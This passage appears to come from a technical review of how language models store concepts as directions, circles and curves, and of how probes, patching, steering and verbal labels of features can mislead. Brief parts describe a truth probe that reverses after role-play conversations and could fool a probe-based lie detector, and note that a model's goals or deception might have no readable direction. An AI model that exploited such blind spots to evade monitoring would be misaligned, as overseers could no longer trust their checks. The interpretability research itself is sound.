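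Guerner and colleagues avoid this by breaking the correlation. They combine the part of one activation inside the candidate subspace with the part of another, independently drawn activation outside it, so that "walk" also occurs with a singular value. They then measure how much the language model's output distribution reveals about the concept, without training another classifier. For verb number in English, the method from *LEACE* found a single direction that contained a large share of the information while leaving other information relatively intact. Changing the component along this direction also let them control verb number in text from two language models, but the same approach did not let them control grammatical gender in French.

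The output changed in the expected way, which is stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy. But some of the independent combinations are activations that no text would produce, and a model may respond to them differently than it normally does.

### Effects through unused pathways

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, rather than removing it, to test whether the model uses it. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, adding a truth direction changed LLaMA-2's true-or-false answers. This shows that later layers respond to the addition, but not that the model normally uses that direction to reach its answers.

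In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a direction that separates inputs can differ from one that affects later layers. They studied activation patching, which replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part of another's. Suppose a layer produces (1, 0) for happy texts and (−1, 0) for other texts. Later layers ignore the first coordinate, even though it tracks happiness. They would respond to a change in the second, which is always zero.

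Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1. The component along this direction is 0.71 for a happy text and −0.71 for another text. Replacing −0.71 with 0.71 adds (1, 1) to the activation, which changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now active. But replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect, because later layers ignore the first coordinate, which is the only one that differs. A researcher who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that this layer passes information about happiness to the output.

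Patching along (1, 1) works because that direction combines two coordinates. One carries the information but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but normally carries no information. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models and called them an interpretability illusion. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output is especially likely to find a direction like this, because it counts any effect, including one through a pathway that ordinary texts never activate.

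In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its interventions. The example above shows that the problem is possible in principle, so the dispute is mainly about how to recognise it and how often it occurs. In this example, comparing the patch with a replacement of the whole layer reveals the problem. That comparison is less decisive in a real network, because replacing a whole layer changes many other features.

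### Concept directions and the training loss

Wang and colleagues (2026) use gradients of the training loss to study how a concept's readability relates to the model's use of it. A language model learns by reducing its loss at predicting the next token, and the gradient of that loss at an activation shows how a small change in each direction would affect the loss. Wang and colleagues measure the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies in the subspace a linear probe uses to read a concept, and compare it with the share expected for a random subspace of the same size.

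Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the probe for a concept uses 10 of them. A random subspace of that size would contain 1% of the total on average. If the probe's subspace contains 4%, its score is log₂(4/1) = 2. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If the random-label probe's subspace contains 2%, its score is 1, and the Concept Energy is 2 − 1 = 1.

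Wang and colleagues calculated Concept Energy for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and word frequency, at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Concept Energy reached its first peak before the probe's selectivity rose most steeply for 11 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But the order depends on how the timing is defined. When they instead used the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest rise in selectivity for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

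Their comparison of probes with behaviour provides more direct evidence that information can be readable without controlling the output. Early in training, language models tend to predict tokens according to how common they are overall, and later they rely more on context. The two Pythia models' predictions came closest to overall token frequencies after 256 and 128 training steps, then moved away from them. Probes could still read a token's frequency from the activations just as well for the rest of training. The frequency information may still have had some influence, but how well probes could read it no longer showed how closely the models' predictions followed it.

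The timing of verb agreement supports the same conclusion. In the smaller model, the ability to read from the activations whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. The two measurements used different sentences, which could explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues state that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. The patching example shows why. Changing the second coordinate would affect the output, so the loss can have a large gradient along that coordinate even though the coordinate is zero for every ordinary text. The direction (1, 1) would then contain half of the gradients' squared length, and a probe for happiness along (1, 0) would contain none. A low share can therefore be a sign that later layers ignore a direction, but a high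 share shows only that they would respond if the activation changed along it.

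## Features that no single fixed direction captures

Some features need a plane or a curve instead of a line, and some directions that work well in short prompts reverse in meaning partway through a conversation. Most of the methods described so far don't account for these cases, because they give each feature one direction and rely on that direction meaning the same thing in every text.

### Linear need not mean one-dimensional

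Elhage and colleagues' 2022 definition combines two claims, which co-author Chris Olah separated in a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. One claim is that every feature is one-dimensional, so the network stores it along a single line. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning they combine by addition and strengthen by scaling, as in Garg and colleagues' sum of representation vectors.

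A feature can behave linearly and still need more than one dimension. Suppose a layer uses two of its dimensions for the colour of an object, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87), blue at (−0.5, −0.87) and the other hues between them on a circle. Scaling red down to (0.3, 0) could represent a faint red, and the network can add a "dog" vector in other dimensions without changing the colour. But the hue depends on the angle, and projecting onto one fixed line can't recover the angle.

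Olah considers it more important that features behave linearly than that each one is one-dimensional. Most interpretability methods need only small changes if some features are multidimensional, but if features don't add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

A pair of one-dimensional features can describe any two-dimensional one, since a plane has two axes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) propose a criterion for when this description is legitimate. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of places might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. A circle meets neither condition. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because a horizontal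 coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0, and they occur together, because both are non-zero at most points on the circle.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are the best-known example. Suppose a layer spaces them evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day about 51.4 degrees past the previous one.

| Day | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0, 1) |
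|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If the days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), projecting onto Monday's direction gives the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Projecting onto (0, 1) gives seven different values, but it puts Monday between Thursday and Friday, and Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 in the plane. No other direction in the plane makes the smallest gap between days larger. If the circle also includes times between the days, every direction gives some pairs of different times the same value.

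One direction is still enough to separate some days from the rest. Monday's reading is 1 and the next highest is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days. Another direction and threshold can pick out the weekend. But no linear probe can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line can cut off only a run of neighbouring points on a circle.

Adding a fixed vector also doesn't move every day forward by the same amount. Adding (−1.22, 0.97) moves Monday to Wednesday, but adding it to Tuesday gives roughly (−0.6, 1.8), which is closer to Wednesday than to Thursday. Rotating the plane by about 103 degrees does move every day forward two days. A layer's weights can perform this rotation because it is linear, but adding a steering vector can't.

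Engels and colleagues found circles like this one in real models using sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that an autoencoder with only two dictionary entries for a circle would need both for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should instead produce many entries around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. They therefore grouped GPT-2's dictionary entries into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

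Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. The same method found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The direction with the most variation usually tracked intensity. Intensity set the radius of the circle, so the full shape was closer to a cone. This fits Olah's account, in which a stronger feature has a longer vector.

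The researchers had picked out the three clusters by eye. Numerical tests based on their criterion then ranked the clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. They found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

### Whether the model uses the circle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product, like the exclusive-ors in the previous section. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did much better on similar questions about months, where Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143.

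Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use their circles. They trained a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a position on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, which removed any other information about the original day at that token and layer. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

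In one layer of Mistral, they also moved activations to points throughout the plane, inside and outside the circle. The results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations shifted along the circle towards the next day. Olah had suggested that such continuity would be a reason to treat a plane as one feature instead of several separate ones.

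### Numbers on a helix

A helix combines a circle with a line, like the thread of a screw. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that this shape describes how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99. Their formula for a number a combines a itself with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

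On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 17 and 27 have the same angle because they have the same last digit, but 27 is further along the line.

With this representation, a model can add numbers by adding angles. On the T = 10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models add this way. Earlier researchers had found the method in small networks and named it the Clock algorithm.

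One experiment tested whether the helix contains the information a model uses. GPT-J was given a sum with the wrong first number, and that number's activation was then replaced with an approximation of the activation for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer at the best layer for four tasks.

| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | a divided by 5, rounded down |
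|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Its nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Helix formula | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the actual activation, while a polynomial with the same number of terms recovers less than half. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix after shuffling the numbers, it had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. But for multiplication and division, the helix does worse than the nine main directions of variation and little or no better than the polynomial. They conclude that the models may use additional structure for these tasks.

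A researcher looking for a single direction for number size in GPT-J would find one, because the main direction of variation among the model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 tracks their size almost linearly. That direction would give a reasonable estimate of a number's size but would not capture the circles that the model appears to use for the last digit.

### An accurate probe on a curved feature

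A linear probe can predict a quantity almost perfectly even when the model stores that quantity along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers could predict this count with a linear probe on an early layer, with an R² of 0.985. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variation.

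Both findings can be true. A probe can also read z exactly from the feature stored as (z, z²) in an earlier section, but that doesn't show which coordinates the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues changed only the six-dimensional part of Claude's activation to match a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing that part harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

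One advantage of a curve is that it can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations have similar lengths. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a ray from the origin instead, the activation for 150 would be 150 times as long as the one for 1. This is a problem for a transformer because its normalisation steps rescale activations, which removes much of the difference in length.

A curve also lets the model compare two quantities with a dot product. Attention heads, which choose the tokens an attention block draws on, can only compare vectors this way. If the model stored the current character count and the line width along straight lines in activation space, their dot product would be a multiple of count × width. For a width of 50, count × width rises steadily from 2,250 at 45 characters to 2,500 at 50, with no distinct change when the line of text is nearly full.

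Suppose the model stores a count or line width of n as a unit vector at an angle of 2n degrees, and an attention head rotates the count's vector by a further 10 degrees. A count of 45 is then at 100 degrees, the same angle as a width of 50, so the dot product of the two vectors is 1, its maximum. At a count of 15, the angles differ by 60 degrees and the dot product is 0.5. For a width of 80, the dot product is highest at a count of 75, so the same head can detect when a line of either width is about to end.

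Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work much like this. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. After it, the cosine was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate of how many characters remain.

The final decision about whether to break the line is close to linear. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a hyperplane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A hyperplane fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

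### When length encodes the value

These shapes can all follow Olah's rules, because the vectors can still add and a stronger feature can still have a longer vector. A representation breaks the rules if it uses a vector's length for something other than strength. As an example, Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues, who found concentric, or "onion", representations of token position in GRUs, which are recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time.

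Suppose a vector's direction identifies a token and its length gives the token's position, with 1 meaning first and 3 meaning second. Then (1, 0) means "token A came first" and (3, 0) means "token A came second", so tripling the vector changes the token's position instead of making a feature stronger. If the vectors for different tokens are spread evenly around the origin, the average activation is the same for both positions, so by the equal-means theorem a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about position.

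This is a stronger counterexample than the weekday circle, because replacing a line with a plane doesn't capture it. But it comes from recurrent networks and doesn't show that transformers store anything this way.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A feature can also have a clear direction in one context and lose it in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked such changes in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, paired each with both answers, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the answer token to predict whether the answer was true. They measured the margin, which is the regression's reading for the true answer minus its reading for the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means false answers have higher readings than true ones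 overall.

In a preliminary experiment, researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin on new science questions became negative. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. The researchers then trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it could succeed only by ignoring the difference between the two.

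The new probe also reversed in two longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Margins stayed positive on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about them, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness one, because the correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute.

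The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Asking for a science-fiction story had much less effect, even when the story contained similar claims. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

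Lampinen and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that the model's beliefs have changed. This explanation also raises the possibility that the direction always tracked what the current speaker would claim, rather than truth. Its meaning could then have stayed the same, and only the name "factuality" would be wrong. In either case, a lie detector built on this probe would classify false statements about chakras as true after such a conversation. The study covers only a few conversations, and because the readings come from a token that already contains the answer, they don't show whether the model used this direction to choose that answer.

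The researchers found a separate direction for steering at the token before the answer. Adding this vector to the activations in an empty conversation made the model more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras, but adding it after the conversation about chakras made the model less likely to answer yes. The effect didn't reverse after the conversation about consciousness, so testing a steering vector in one long conversation doesn't show that it will work in another.

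### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Steering can be unreliable even when the kind of prompt stays the same. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work on Llama 2-7B-Chat had found that this method worked well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others, and that it could push individual answers the wrong way.

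The steering vector is the average difference between matched pairs of examples. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). But the first two have a cosine of 0.995 with that average and the second two only 0.45, so the average describes the second two poorly. Steering was also more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were easier to separate along the steering vector.

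The weekday circle is an extreme case, because the seven differences between each day and the day two days later point in seven evenly spaced directions. They all have the same length, so they average to exactly (0, 0). This method would therefore give no direction for "two days later", even though the plane represents the relation perfectly.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the activation differences could also point in different directions because a dataset mixes several behaviours under the same name. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors had clearly different directions but similar overall performance, which suggests that a behaviour doesn't have one correct steering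 direction.

The training data may also affect whether a relation has a direction. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues. It found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Linear methods are often tested on capitals, so a method that does well there may still fail on relations that are rarer in the training data.

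### Regions instead of directions

In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed a different unit of analysis because, they argue, directions leave out the network's non-linear steps, which can make the same direction have different effects at different lengths. Suppose two ReLU neurons both read the first coordinate of an activation, and the second neuron has a bias of −2. They output (1, 0) when the coordinate is 1 and (4, 2) when it is 4. Making the incoming activation longer therefore turns the next layer's output by about 27 degrees.

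Each ReLU neuron has a flat boundary between the activations that switch it on and those that leave it off. These boundaries divide activation space into regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are on, so the layers that follow act as a single affine map. Black and colleagues suggest treating groups of neighbouring polytopes that transform activations in similar ways as the basic unit of meaning.

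Black and colleagues' evidence doesn't clearly favour polytopes, which are regions of activation space, over directions. When they grouped nearby activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. But the directions they found with a standard method also mostly had one meaning each. Increasing the length of the activations for a picture of a cougar made the image classifier label it a cheetah. They would expect the label to change if length matters, but it changed only to another big cat. The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues concede that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions.

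### How much a subspace can rescue

In a note for Anthropic, Olah gives a reason to keep most of the existing methods. Each point on a circle or curve, scaled up and down, traces a ray with a fixed meaning. A direction can still represent a property chosen in advance, such as whether the day is Monday. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis in a similar way, treating an activation as the sum of many features, each with its own small subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the others.

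A set of directions can describe a curve, as with the character counts. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary entries that are each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three of them are active at a time, and together they closely reconstruct the curve. Someone studying the ten entries separately would have ten partial descriptions of one quantity and might not notice the rotation that lets the model use it. Describing the whole curve is simpler, but practical mainly when researchers already know which quantity to look for.

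Fitting a subspace with more than one dimension works for circles, helices and curves, but it doesn't solve the problems posed by onion representations or changing contexts. A plane fitted to short prompts is no more guaranteed than a line to keep its meaning in a long conversation.

Smith's argument against the strong hypothesis applies to planes and regions as well as directions. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguishes explicit representations, in which part of a system stands for a piece of knowledge, from tacit ones, in which the system only behaves as though it had that knowledge. Explicit representations can't explain everything a system does, because at some point it has to act without consulting another representation. For example, a chess player might choose a move by consulting an internal picture of the board, but the picture doesn't explain how the player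 chooses a move from it.

Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations. It may choose one move because a search 200 moves deep showed that move had better prospects. The program must store the move it chose, but it may have no variable that represents the reason for the choice.

Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights, so the example shows only what is possible. This possibility matters most for properties such as goals and deception. Smith points out that many animals act as though they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, even though they may have no internal representation of that aim. If a language model pursued a goal in the same way, researchers who found no direction or plane for the goal would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't have it.

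## Directions compared with verbal labels

Researchers usually refer to a direction by a short verbal label, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". People can remember and search for a label, unlike a list of four thousand numbers. But "the deception feature" doesn't specify the direction's layer or the data and method used to find it, and it may not describe what the direction tracks. The case for relying on directions instead is based on four claims: a direction gives every input a number, labels don't identify features, labels often come from unrepresentative examples, and researchers can use a direction to show that a label is wrong.

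### A number for every input

The label "plural nouns" clearly covers "cats" and excludes "slowly". It is less clear whether it covers "scissors", which takes a plural verb but can refer to one object, or "news", which ends in s but takes a singular verb. Two people who both understand the label could classify these words differently. A direction gives each activation a number, which is the dot product of the two vectors. This might be 1.9 for "cats", 1.1 for "scissors" and 0.2 for "news" (invented numbers), and anyone with the same model and direction would get the same values.

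People who write labels for directions know that the labels don't match them exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) released hand-written labels for several hundred sparse autoencoder entries, some with notes, alongside *Sparse Feature Circuits*. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted 70 entries with notes, of which 39 contained a hedge such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except".

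However, a low reading doesn't always mean that a little of the property is present. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, point out that many autoencoder entries make sense only at high activations. Their example comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. One entry responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its activation range, but to all sorts of text below that.

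Quirke and colleagues forced every activation to be 0 or 1. This made the average feature easier to explain, but it also produced more features that were active extremely often, including one that was active on over half of all tokens. These features tended to have no clear meaning. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the version without this restriction scored slightly better. A direction therefore gives a definite activation value even in a borderline case, but someone still has to find out what that value means.

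### One label for many features

McCann's main finding is that a label often does not identify a single entry. The 722 labelled entries, from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, had only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 entries, and 82.1% of entries shared a label with at least one other. McCann calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, where one unit has several meanings.

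McCann measures the labels' ambiguity in bits. Picking out one of N equally likely entries takes log₂ N bits. Suppose four entries have the labels A, A, B and C, so that identifying one takes 2 bits. B and C each identify a single entry, while A leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Half of the entries have the label A, so 0.5 bits remain on average, and the labels provide 1.5 of the 2 bits. Identifying one of the 722 entries takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 and leave 2.85, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely entries.

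This count pools two models and many layers, whereas anyone who uses a label in practice also knows which layer they are studying. The label and location together identify more than the label alone, but several entries can still share both. The "plural nouns" entries came from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of between five and six per combination, and ten entries labelled "she" all came from a single combination. Pooling the models doesn't explain the result either, because the labels conveyed 61.8% of the bits for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia when McCann analysed them separately.

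The exact figures depend heavily on this collection. Many of the entries concern grammatical number, so their labels probably repeat more than those of a random sample would. But McCann counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which understates the overlap. The 470 entries from Gemma and 277 from Pythia sum to 747, which doesn't quite match the reported total, even allowing for the one duplicate McCann mentions. People wrote all the labels, and McCann expects automatic labels to repeat more often but did not test this.

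Each entry in a dictionary has its own decoder row, so a direction identifies an entry within that dictionary, though a serial number would work just as well. The annotators' notes describe how some of the "plural nouns" entries differ: one is active in "algebra contexts", another in "multiple languages", and others predict "are" or "were". The vectors distinguish these entries, but a person needs a description to understand how they differ. Dictionaries also change with the random seed, so another training run may contain no matching vector.

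Some collisions may also be correct. McCann acknowledges that a model might represent the same property in several layers as part of one computation. In that case the entries should share a label, and only the location needs to be added.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The usual way to label a direction is to run a large collection of text through the model and look for what the texts with the highest readings have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong. When they ran questions from the website Quora through BERT, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a business card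 or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

Other neurons were similar to neuron 221. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of a neuron's top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

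BERT's geometry helps to explain why one direction can seem to match different labels on different datasets. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so some cluster of similar sentences will have the highest readings along any direction. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so that cluster can differ between datasets. Suppose that Quora questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and those about cooking near (1, 5), while Wikipedia sentences about battles lie near (3, −5) and those about plants near (1, −5). Along the direction (1, 0), the highest reading is about 3 in both datasets, but it belongs to songs on Quora and battles on Wikipedia, so neither "songs" nor "battles" describes the direction.

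The study also doesn't support directions over neurons, because annotators found patterns in the top sentences of random directions just as often as in those of neurons, in 82% of sets. The result is evidence against labelling a neuron or direction only from the examples that activate it most strongly.

A direction can track a property in one collection of text but not in another, which is a problem for directions as well as for their verbal labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how often a word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's axis. They found such a trend for 27.0% of word and neuron pairs in novels and 22.7% in one set of Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% showed a trend in both. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, about 6% of pairs would show one in both by chance.

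A word that often accompanies a property can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an autoencoder entry that is active on "wait" when a model is revising its plan, but also in sentences that involve no revision. Someone who saw only the examples of revision might label it "backtracking". When the researchers removed such cue words, two ordinary autoencoders detected less than 5% of the backtracking. A version trained on the average activation over longer passages detected 66%, so the information was still in the activations, but not in the entries that someone would have labeled "backtracking".

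Automatic labels have failed stricter tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the labelled concept and on no others, and whether the model used the neuron to process that concept. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model processed the labelled concepts. This may be partly because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short label could describe well. Huang and colleagues question both whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right unit to explain.

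### When a feature gets stronger

A label that fits a feature at ordinary strengths may not fit it at higher ones. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a Qwen3-1.7B feature that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in passages such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They added the feature's direction to the model's activations at several strengths and collected 96 answers at each strength to questions such as "Are you sentient?"

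| Strength of the added direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers, as one would expect from its label, but adding it also reduced them. At a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of an activation, the model began to write in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection".

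Only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The case did not meet the researchers' preset rule for a coherent change of style. They found a clearer case in Gemma-2-2B-it. Subtracting the direction of an entry with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary was about as varied as in normal text. This test used only three prompts, with 36 answers at each strength.

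Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often this happens. They screened 50 entries in the Qwen model and found no other coherent change, but the text at high strengths was so repetitive that the screen could easily have missed one. They also wrote their labels from their own sample of model outputs, so a broader sample might have produced a better label.

These results show that a label can be incomplete, and suggest that a direction may not measure a single property either. The same vector was associated with disclaimers at one strength and a different voice at another. Someone who ignored the label and treated the reading as the amount of one property would have made the same mistake as someone who relied on it.

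### How directions overturned a label in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move traps one or more lines of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves, although its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

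"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained on Othello moves kept track of the board, using probes trained to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than the disc's colour.

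| What the probe predicts | Type of probe | Accuracy at the first point measured | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear colour probe started out almost no better than always guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game, which was right 61.8% of the time. Colour depends on an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute from those two directions (see the section on separability).

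To find legal moves, the network needs only information about which player owns each disc. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules of Othello refer to a player's own discs and the opponent's, not to black and white. The study found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and linear probes worked even on a one-layer network.

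Readings along a direction can show that its label is wrong. Suppose the reading for one square is 1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A researcher who looked only at positions with black to move would get 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white disc, and might label the direction "black disc". In positions with white to move, the researcher would get −1 for every black disc and 1 for every white disc, and would see that the label was wrong.

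Nanda and colleagues also used the directions to edit the network's representation of the board. They added the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, to make the network treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which used their nonlinear probes, left 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. These results show that adding a direction changes the network's predictions in the way its label implies, which the probes' accuracy alone could not have shown.

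This is the best example of a direction correcting a label, but the correction was narrow. The activations did contain information about colour, which nonlinear probes could read with 98.7% accuracy. Only the assumption that "black" named a direction was wrong. The failed probes also gave no indication of a better name, so a person had to think of "mine" and "yours" before anyone could test them.

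Nanda and colleagues describe the original mistake as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They add that it isn't always clear which description is natural. Suppose a model calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons represents the square of the distance between them. The neuron could count as a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in the formula for gravity.

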